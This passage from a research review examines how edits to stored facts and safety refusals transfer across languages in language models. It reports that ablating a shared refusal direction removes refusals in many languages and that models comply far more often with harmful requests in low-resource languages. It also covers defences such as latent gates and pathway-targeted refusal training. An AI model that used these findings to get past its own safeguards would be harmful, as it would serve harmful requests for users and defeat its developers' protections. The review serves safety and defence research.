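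The results for Hindi and Bengali are harder to explain this way. Ifergan and colleagues group them as Devanagari languages and report relatively high sharing between them in BLOOM and Mistral, but Bengali has its own script, so the two languages write names as different strings. Hindi and Bengali are closely related, but in BLOOM 28% of edits also transferred from Italian to Hindi, which share neither a script nor recent ancestry. Some facts in BLOOM therefore seem to be stored in a form that the model can use across several scripts.

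Extra training in a language helped only a little. In a version of Mistral with additional Hebrew training, 90% of edits made in Hebrew and 83% of those made in English worked in the language of the edit. Only 10% of the Hebrew edits also worked in English, and 6% of the English edits in Hebrew. When facts don't carry over, users miss many that the model can give in another language. Ifergan and colleagues found that, on average across four models, a model got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in its best language and 11.8% in an average one.

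### Measuring harm as a direction

For behaviour, there is no subject or object to move between prompts. Researchers instead compute a difference between average states, as in activation steering. Let h(x) be the state at the last token of request x at some layer, μ_H the average of h(x) over the harmful requests, and μ_N the average over the harmless ones. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the means, scaled to length one:

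v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness score of a new request is then its position along this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Real states have thousands of numbers, but if a state had just two, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones, v would be (1, 0) and the score would be the state's first number.

A high score shows only that the two groups differ. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers remove it from the model's activations, or add more of it, and count refusals again. If removing it makes refusals disappear, the model was relying on something along that direction to refuse.

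Oppong and colleagues call such a direction a refusal direction and others call it a harmfulness direction, but it can reflect both.

### A common direction in 14 languages, and its limits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages. When they removed the refusal direction computed from English, models complied with far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in the languages where the models had previously refused. Adding a direction brought compliance to near zero in most languages.

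If German refusals had a separate mechanism, removing an English direction should have left them mostly intact, but it didn't. This result is strong evidence that refusals in many languages depend on a common internal signal in the finished models. It doesn't show that English training alone created the signal, because the developers may have trained the models on refusals in several languages.

Wang and colleagues also found that the directions for different languages are nearly parallel, but they computed these directions after dropping the harmful requests that the model did not tend to refuse. The result therefore shows that refusals look alike inside the model when they occur, not how often a harmful request in a given language triggers one.

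Wang and colleagues examined three models most closely, and these complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 10% in English. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma-2-9B's activations lowered its compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

They attribute such gaps to the states for harmful and harmless requests being less well separated outside English. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. On a measure where higher scores mean the two groups are more compact and distinct, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

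Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with before and after the English direction was added. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Language | Before | After | Share of compliance removed |
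|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24 | 1 | 96 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 41 | 53 |
| Tajik | 92 | 43 | 53 |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but removed only about half of it in Bashkir and Tajik. The reduction in Yoruba was similar in the earlier experiment, which used a different model. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Compliance rates alone can't show whether the model became better at refusing harmful requests or just refused more of everything.

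The reverse test checks whether a direction computed from Bashkir or Tajik affects other languages. Ivanova concludes that neither reliably changes refusals in any language. This is roughly right for Bashkir, whose removal raised compliance in English only from 5% to 6%. But removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. These are large effects for a direction from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses. The Tajik direction may contain much of the signal the languages share, along with a lot of noise.

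At the layer Ivanova used for the main tests, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction aligned better with English in later layers, and the Tajik direction did so in earlier ones. This could mean that the signal forms at a different depth in each language, but the best match among dozens of layers and several token positions will also be fairly high by chance. The translations may also be unreliable, particularly the Bashkir ones, which Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian and Turkish.

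### Harm scores that are too low

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the same dataset to 23 languages and asked whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to detect that the request is harmful. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web text. Ten languages had more than 1% each, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests for each language.

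Between the high- and low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9% on average, but much further in two of the three models than in the third:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample of 600.

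Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other languages. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and well above chance even for the weakest combination of model and language. In several cases the AUC was high even though the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

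A high AUC can occur alongside a low refusal rate because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 4. In English, harmful requests score about 6 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful requests score about 3 and harmless ones about −1. The gap between the groups is the same and the AUC is still perfect, but the model refuses none of the requests.

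Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, but still higher than harmless requests. When Aziz and colleagues added increasing amounts of the direction, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, but they peaked at a larger amount than in high-resource languages.

However, the two groups of requests differ in more than harmfulness. The harmful ones come from collections of malicious instructions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A direction that responds to mentions of weapons and crime would separate the two groups in any language in which the model knows those words, even if it didn't represent what the user wants to do. Classifiers built from these directions also worked on two other safety benchmarks, MultiJail and IndoSafety, where the best version for Gemma-2-9B had a balanced accuracy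 of 93% and 90% respectively. These results make it less likely that the directions reflect a quirk of one dataset, but they could still reflect a general sensitivity to topics.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Oppong and colleagues, who found almost no trace of the English direction in four African languages. Both studies tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Their different measures may partly explain the conflict, since a shift only a few per cent as long as the English one can still separate two groups if scores within each group vary little. But this can't explain Oppong and colleagues' negative values, such as those for Amharic in both models. The studies also used different requests and layers, and computed the reference direction from different languages. Nobody has yet run both measurements on the same data.

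### A gate for refusals

If the scores are merely too low, a small correction should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues built what they call a few-shot latent gate, which works while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. Together they span a space of ten dimensions, which captures more than a single direction.
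2. Train a simple classifier on the position of each request in this space. The examples come from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
3. Choose the score above which the classifier labels a request harmful.
4. If it labels a new request harmful, add the high-resource harmfulness direction to the model's state. Otherwise, remove that direction.

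They judged the gate by selectivity, which is the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero. They compared it with CAST and AdaSteer, two existing steering methods that they adapted to the same data. The averages for the six low-resource languages and three models were:

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity |
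|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 43.9 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| Gate, high-resource examples only | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| Gate, with 32 + 32 target-language examples | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST, with the same examples | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same examples | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified model, and AdaSteer did much worse, so the unmodified model is the best baseline for the gate. The gate improves on it by about 20 points. Examples in the target language account for half of that gain on average, and for all of it in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 with only high-resource examples, then rose to 41.5 when target-language examples were added. A boundary learned in high-resource languages therefore doesn't always hold in other languages, even when the underlying direction does.

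Aziz and colleagues report that the gate preserves general ability, because scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. This is weak evidence, since the models had little measurable ability to lose. Most scores were between 23% and 31% both before and after, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The rate of refused harmless requests is a more useful check, and it rose by only three points.

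Many harmful requests still got through. Aziz and colleagues divided these into requests that the classifier had missed and requests that it had labelled harmful but the model still did not refuse. Combining that division with the refusal rates gives the approximate fate of all harmful requests in the low-resource languages, in per cent:

| Model | Refused | Missed by the classifier | Labelled harmful, still not refused |
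|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 | 12 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

In Gemma, nearly all the remaining failures are classification errors. In the other two models, about a quarter of harmful requests did not lead to a refusal even after the gate had detected the harm and added the direction. A low score therefore can't explain all the failures in those models. Either the direction was added at a fixed strength that was too weak for some requests, or something later in the model failed to turn the signal into a refusal.

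### Readable from outside, or used by the model

Even if a classifier can detect harmfulness from a model's state, the model may not use that information. A classifier could probably also detect the length of a request, which has no bearing on whether the model should refuse. The title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues describes the missing refusals as failures to act, but they might equally be failures to recognise harm in a form that the rest of the model can use.

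Removing the direction is a good test in high-resource languages, where it eliminates most of the model's refusals. The model rarely refuses in low-resource languages, so the evidence there comes mainly from adding the direction. This shows that the model can be made to refuse a Khmer request, but not that it had detected the harm itself, because the experimenter added the direction. In the gate, a classifier trained on labelled examples separates harmful from harmless requests, and the model only has to respond to the result.

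A fairer test would shift the model's activations toward refusal by the same amount for every request. If the model already represents the harm, but slightly too weakly to trigger a refusal, it should then refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. Because the shift is the same for every request, that difference would have to come from the model.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, ran such a test on Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main languages of India. They used requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and paired each harmful request with a closely matched benign one to remove much of the difference in topic. They then took the Indian-language requests that the model had answered and added the harmfulness direction to its activations as it wrote, using the same amount for every request. The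 model refused 65% of the harmful requests (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size changed the outcome for only about 13% of the harmful requests.

This is the best evidence that a model can detect harm in a language and still fail to act on it. The sample was small, though, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, with 90% to 95% of the characters in English script even when the request was in an Indian language. The model may detect harm so well in Tamil because it has in effect restated the request in English, which the models that Aziz and colleagues tested don't normally do. However, Kompella and Mahajan measured the directions themselves on the request, before any reasoning.

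In a middle layer, those directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the Indian languages and 0.90 between English and each of them. The language was also hardest to identify from the model's state there. A classifier identified it 99.6% of the time in an early layer, 40% in the middle and 96% at the end, with 17% expected by chance. English still had an advantage, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about 1.5 times as large in English as in the other languages, which fits the low scores in the 23-language study.

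Kompella and Mahajan also computed a separate direction for refusing, by comparing the states behind refusals with those behind harmful answers. It was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, so detecting harm and refusing involve different changes to this model's internal state. The two are still connected, because adding the harmfulness direction led to refusals. Adding the refusal direction hardly ever did, though this was tested on only five cases, so that direction may be a by-product of refusing rather than its cause.

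Languages seem to share less of a model's processing towards its final layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. In the middle layer, the ten experts most strongly associated with harmful requests overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages, with an average Jaccard index of 0.43. By the last layer, the index had fallen to 0.03, about the level expected by chance. The overlap rose and fell in the same way in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this could be why refusals fail in one language and not in another. However, the evidence is correlational, and some separation is expected in the last layer, where the model produces words in a particular language.

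### Safety features that also carry a language

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied this late stage in the same three models as Aziz and colleagues. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express each internal state as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, chosen from many thousands. For each of eight languages, they selected the five features that best predicted a harmful response, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the language.

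Their "harm features" predict whether the model is about to respond harmfully, not whether it recognises that a request is harmful. Such a feature could be active because the model has missed the harm, or because it recognises the harm but is about to comply anyway.

They called safety and language entangled when the two sets of features point in similar directions. In the late layers, where the safety features were most informative, the average similarity between harm features and language features was 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B, and only about 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B.

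These figures matched the side effects of changing the features. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five harm features for Hindi, all three models gave fewer harmful responses. But Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their text in Hindi, while Gemma continued in Hindi almost as before. In a second test, the researchers replaced safety features for Vietnamese with ones for Chinese. The share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the two sets of features were very similar, but by only 5 points in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. The evidence that entanglement matches side effects comes from a handful of such experiments, with five features each.

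Entanglement could also explain why Llama-3.1-8B often refused in the wrong language after Krasnodębska and colleagues trained it in English. The internal change that produces a refusal may also make the model more likely to write in English. Nobody has measured the entanglement in those retrained models.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar argue that refusals are harder to transfer between languages than the detection of harm. This would agree with Aziz and colleagues, but Upadhyaya and Sikdar's measurements don't clearly support it. In the late layers of Llama, languages were more alike in their harmless features, which include those for refusals, than in their harm features. Gemma showed the opposite. Neither set of features measures whether the model has recognised a harmful request, so the comparison can't show whether refusal or harm detection transfers better.

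The models with more entangled features also had more failures remaining after the gate. Qwen and Llama, whose features are more entangled, each failed to refuse about a quarter of harmful requests in low-resource languages even though the gate had detected the harm. Gemma, which has little entanglement, failed in this way on fewer than 1% of the requests. Three models are far too few to establish a connection, and the two studies have no low-resource language in common. But the pattern would make sense if part of the refusal mechanism in Qwen and Llama worked only in combination with particular languages.

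## What has to be added to make a correction transfer

When an English edit fails on a Hindi question, the question may not have triggered the edit, or it may have triggered a change that the model can express only in English. Repairs help distinguish these causes because each one adds something different. If a repair works even in languages it did not use, what it added is a clue to what the original correction lacked.

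### Putting the new fact in the prompt

The simplest repair leaves the model's weights unchanged and shows the model the fact whenever a question needs it. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *CLICKER*. For example, the system might store the false statement, in English, that the official language of the United Nations is Indonesian, and a user might then ask about this in Chinese.

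1. A retriever compares the Chinese question with the stored facts and picks the closest one. If the similarity is below a threshold, the model gets the question with nothing added.
2. Otherwise, the system puts the English fact in front of the Chinese question, along with 16 worked examples in both languages.
3. A last prompt makes sure that the answer is in the language of the question.

The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the new one when the facts were stored in English, in per cent:

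| Question in | Qwen2.5-7B, edit question | Qwen2.5-7B, reworded | GPT-4o-mini, edit question | GPT-4o-mini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 86.0 | 83.0 | 98.5 | 96.8 |
| French | 81.5 | 69.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Japanese | 77.5 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| Chinese | 93.0 | 84.8 | 96.5 | 93.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B also scored 82% in Japanese and 88% in Chinese, although its developer lists neither as a supported language. The models can therefore understand the question and phrase the answer in these languages, so weight edits must fail there for some other reason. IKE's results on Bi-ZsRE had already suggested this for Chinese.

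This is weak evidence about how the model stores its own facts, since the model only has to translate a sentence it has just read. The result also depends partly on the retriever. Jiang and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions and facts in different languages, including all five languages in the test, so how well it would work in a sixth is unknown.

The fact also transfers too easily. For each edit, the researchers asked ten questions about the same relation for other subjects, such as the official language of South Africa. In Chinese, 98% of the answers stayed the same. When the researchers forced the worked examples into every prompt, that figure fell to 0.1%. So nearly all of the locality comes from leaving the prompt unchanged when the retriever finds no relevant fact.

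The system stores each correction in one language and uses it in all the others. Someone has to maintain the store and a retriever that covers every language. A question took about 0.8 seconds on average, less than half as long as with ReMaKE, but the largest store tested held fewer than 1,000 facts.

### Training the model to carry facts over

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, also put the new fact in the prompt, but they first trained the model to use such facts across languages. A typical training example gives a new fact in English, followed by a question about it and the answer, both in Chinese. Other examples contain an unrelated question, whose answer should not change. In a second stage, they used ORPO, a preference method similar in purpose to DPO, to train the model to prefer the correct Chinese answer over flawed ones, such as answers in English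 or clumsy transliterations.

All the training examples were in English and Chinese, so the other languages test whether what the model learned generalises. The table gives percentage scores for Llama2-7B on English edits, with partial credit for overlapping tokens. FT-L is a restricted form of fine-tuning. LTE is an earlier method that trains a model to use facts in its prompt, and X-KDE is the new method.

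| Question in | FT-L | MEMIT | IKE | LTE | X-KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Chinese | 51.8 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| German | 39.8 | 64.8 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 87.4 |
| Czech | 41.8 | 62.4 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 92.8 |
| Turkish | 36.9 | 49.2 | 76.9 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Russian | 39.8 | 44.5 | 67.6 | 72.0 | 89.3 |
| Thai | 36.4 | 36.4 | 54.4 | 62.0 | 89.7 |

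FT-L hardly worked even in English, so its scores in other languages are probably close to what the unedited model would score. If so, MEMIT's English edits had a clear effect in German, Czech and Turkish, a small one in Russian and none in Thai or Chinese. X-KDE scored between 85% and 93% in all ten languages outside its training data, including those written in other scripts.

When Wu and colleagues removed the cross-lingual examples from X-KDE's training data, its scores on Bi-ZsRE exactly matched LTE's. LTE therefore appears to be the same training without those examples, which makes it a useful control. Adding examples that cross between English and Chinese raised the Thai score from 62% to 90%, although the training data contained no Thai.

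The model may have learned from these examples mostly to answer in the language of the question. A model that answers a German question with an English name is often marked correct because the name is spelled the same in German, but this doesn't happen in Thai, which uses a different script. This would explain why IKE and LTE scored lowest in Thai, Russian and Chinese, the only three of the twelve languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Xiang and colleagues' unlearning experiment also supports this explanation.

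X-KDE improved on LTE only in stating the edited fact. On questions that require a further step of reasoning, X-KDE averaged 58% and LTE 60% in the ten languages without training data. These results don't support Wu and colleagues' description of the model as internalising the edited knowledge.

The training takes roughly 288,000 examples, going by the listed datasets, but it only has to happen once, and each new fact then needs a single English sentence. Locality was 93% in English but averaged 80% in the ten languages without training data, compared with 98% for MEMIT, whose edits carried over to those languages much less well. Scores on two English tests of common sense fell by about 5 points each. Chinese ability rose sharply (from 5% to 45% on one test), so some of the improvement in Chinese may come from better Chinese in general, though that can't explain the improvement in Thai.

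### Naming the subject in every language

An editor can supply the matches between names in different languages instead of teaching the model to make them. *BabelEdits* (Green, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) takes the names of people, places and other entities in 60 languages from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary and encyclopaedia. Its editor, BabelReFT, uses representation fine-tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small module to change its internal states. BabelReFT has one module per entity and switches it on wherever any of the entity's names appears. The English and Hindi names for the Space Needle, and any alternative spellings, would all activate the same module.

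The list of names serves as the key in the ROME formula, so a Hindi name receives the whole change even if its representation in the model barely resembles that of the English name. Green and colleagues report that this method carried edits across languages better than existing methods. The model also kept more of its general ability after many successive edits, which they attribute to the separate modules.

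Recognising the name may still not be enough, because Verma and colleagues' training to align the keys didn't change the Hindi answers. A module that helps in Hindi must therefore also lead the model to a Hindi answer. Because the module depends on a list of names, it would not apply to a question about "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair". The module holds one correction per entity, but somebody had to compile the names it attaches to, so its success is no evidence that the model itself connects them.

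### Changing neurons that languages share

If a model used the same neurons for a fact in every language, an editor could change those neurons and nothing else. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, tried to do this with a method called LU-LAFNs:

1. Write 30 paraphrases of the question in each language and record which MLP neurons are active most often.
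2. Keep the neurons that pass this test in every language.
3. Search for one change Δ to their activations, at the last token of the subject, that produces the new answer in all the languages.
4. Store Δ with the subject's names and apply it whenever one of those names appears in a question.

If x_ℓ is the question in language ℓ and o\*_ℓ the new answer in that language, the search in the third step minimises the average over all languages of

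−log P(o\*_ℓ | x_ℓ, Δ)

along with a penalty that protects the subject's other properties. ROME's search has only the English answer to aim for, whereas this one has the answer in every language it is meant to reach.

Zhang and colleagues edited facts in 12 languages at once and tested them in the same 12. The averages below are the percentages of exact matches for Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA fine-tuning trains small matrices added to the weights, and the MEMIT version computes a separate change for each language.

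| Method | Edit question | Reworded question | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 96.3 | 87.2 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT in 12 languages | 69.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 |
| LU-LAFNs | 94.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on all 12 languages taught the new answers equally well but badly damaged the model's other answers. LU-LAFNs achieve perfect locality through the fourth step, because a question that doesn't name the subject reaches an unmodified model. A question about another property of the same subject would still trigger the change, and ROME and MEMIT make mistakes on this kind of question in English.

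The choice of neurons seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues repeated the English and Chinese edits with the same number of neurons picked at random, and the average over all scores fell only from 74.9 to 74.7. This is a weak test, because the method had selected 68% of the neurons in each edited layer of Llama-3.1-8B and 96% in Qwen2-7B, so a random choice would include most of the same ones. A set that large also barely restricts the edit to shared neurons. With only 5% of the neurons, the average was still 70.3, above every competing method, but there is no random comparison at that size.

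A single change, Δ, can serve 12 languages. It is the same whether the user asks in French or Thai, so later layers must turn it into different words. Δ worked well in a middle layer, where the average score was 73.4, and hardly at all in the last layer, where the average was 33.4. We would expect this if the middle layers held something common to the languages and the last layer prepared particular words. But Δ has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it could instead contain a separate instruction for each language.

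In an early experiment on Llama2-7B, Zhang and colleagues gave the method only English data. Its average over four scores was 80.0 in English and 37.3 in Chinese, less than a point above MEMIT. Much of the 37.3 probably comes from locality, one of the four scores. If the store held only the English name, the Chinese questions would never have activated the change, so the store rather than the neurons could have caused the failure. In either case, the method needed data in the other language. It writes a set of answers at the same time, in a shared place.

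On Llama-3.1-8B, editing in English and Chinese at once, rather than in English alone, lowered MEMIT's average score in English from 68.2 to 58.6 but raised LU-LAFNs' slightly, from 72.9 to 73.9. Hu and colleagues saw no such conflict between languages with MEMIT on Llama3-8B, so it doesn't always occur.

MEMLA, by Xie and colleagues (2024), belongs to the same family and uses a mask over neurons to restrict LoRA training. Null-space constraints, such as the projection in AlphaEdit, instead restrict changes in order to protect locality. They add no information about another language, which fits AlphaEdit's poor transfer from English to distant languages on Llama-3.1-8B.

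### Refusal training aimed at shared pathways

For refusals, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, combined a restriction on which weights could change with training data in several languages. Their method has three steps:

1. In each language, find the neurons that contribute most to refusing harmful requests, and drop those that also contribute most to ordinary answers.
2. Link neurons in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one changes the other. These links form the safety pathways for that language.
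3. Train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, in English and in translation, but update only the weights that belong to the English pathways. These are between 0.5% and 0.7% of the total.

The pathways that English shares with another language seem to matter. Replacing the activity of these shared pathways with its average on harmless requests raised the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to random pathways of equal size changed almost nothing.

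Miao and colleagues then compared training on English alone with training on English and translations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two multilingual test sets, AdvBench-x and MultiJail:

| Training data | Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| English only | 1.2 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 23.4 |
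| English and translations | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

Training on English data alone did worse than the mixture every time, and it seems to have made Qwen3-8B less safe on MultiJail. That result may be a reporting error. In another comparison, the untrained Qwen3-8B scores 14.4% on AdvBench-x and 28.1% on MultiJail, so the two starting figures may have been swapped in this one. If so, English training left the MultiJail rate roughly unchanged. On Gemma, English training alone removed about two-thirds of the harmful answers, similar to the substantial but incomplete transfer that Krasnodębska and colleagues found. The mixture also contains more examples, which could explain some of its advantage.

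The researchers tested transfer to languages outside the training data by training Gemma-2-9B repeatedly, leaving out one language each time. On MultiJail, harmful answers in the left-out language fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The average across five left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The correction transferred, but Gemma was already fairly safe, and each training run still covered several other languages.

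It is less clear that the transfer depends on the pathways. With the full mixture of languages, the researchers also trained random pathways of the same size, with these results on MultiJail, in per cent:

| Model | Before | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

In Gemma and Qwen3, the choice of pathways accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In Llama, randomly chosen pathways gave most of the benefit, so most of it must have come from the data. There is no comparison with random pathways for the left-out languages.

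The side effects were small. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge in several languages changed by about a point or less in Llama and Qwen3. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. Refusals of ordinary multilingual knowledge questions stayed below 0.6% in all three models. But XSTest was written in English, and knowledge questions rarely sound dangerous, so these checks could miss a model that had started refusing harmless questions about medicines or knives in Swahili.

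Refusal training partly transfers to languages with no training examples, but it works better when each language has its own examples. The same was true of Aziz and colleagues' gate.

### Translations as extra paraphrases

Adding a Hindi translation to an edit is much like adding another English paraphrase. It covers one more wording but, according to Ye and colleagues' non-identifiability argument, doesn't determine the model's answers to any other wordings. If the model is trained on the Hindi question and then answers it correctly, that doesn't show that its English and Hindi answers now depend on the same stored fact, or that it would also give the new answer to a Tamil question.

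Paraphrases play a smaller part in LU-LAFNs, which uses them only to choose neurons. Leaving them out lowered its average score on Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.2 points, so the new answers in each language mattered much more than the paraphrases.

Translations do have one advantage as training data. An edit that only links the string "Space Needle" to the string "Paris" can fit any number of English paraphrases, but it can't fit a Hindi translation, which contains neither string. To fit both, a model must either find something they have in common or learn a separate association for each language. It can always learn separate associations, but it needs more of them as the number of languages grows.

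Only testing in a language left out of the repair can show which of these has happened. X-KDE did well in ten such languages, but the model carried over a general skill in using facts from the prompt, not a change to a stored fact. The refusal training did fairly well in five. Most of the languages in these experiments have plenty of text, and Durrani and colleagues list the lack of tests in low-resource languages as a continuing problem for multilingual editing.

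Zhang and colleagues' 12-language experiment could provide the missing test for stored facts. A researcher would search for Δ using the answers in the 11 languages other than Thai, add the subject's Thai name to the store so that a Thai question activates the change, and check whether the model gives the new answer in Thai. If it did, the change would have to work through something Thai shares with the other languages, because the search would not have used a Thai answer.
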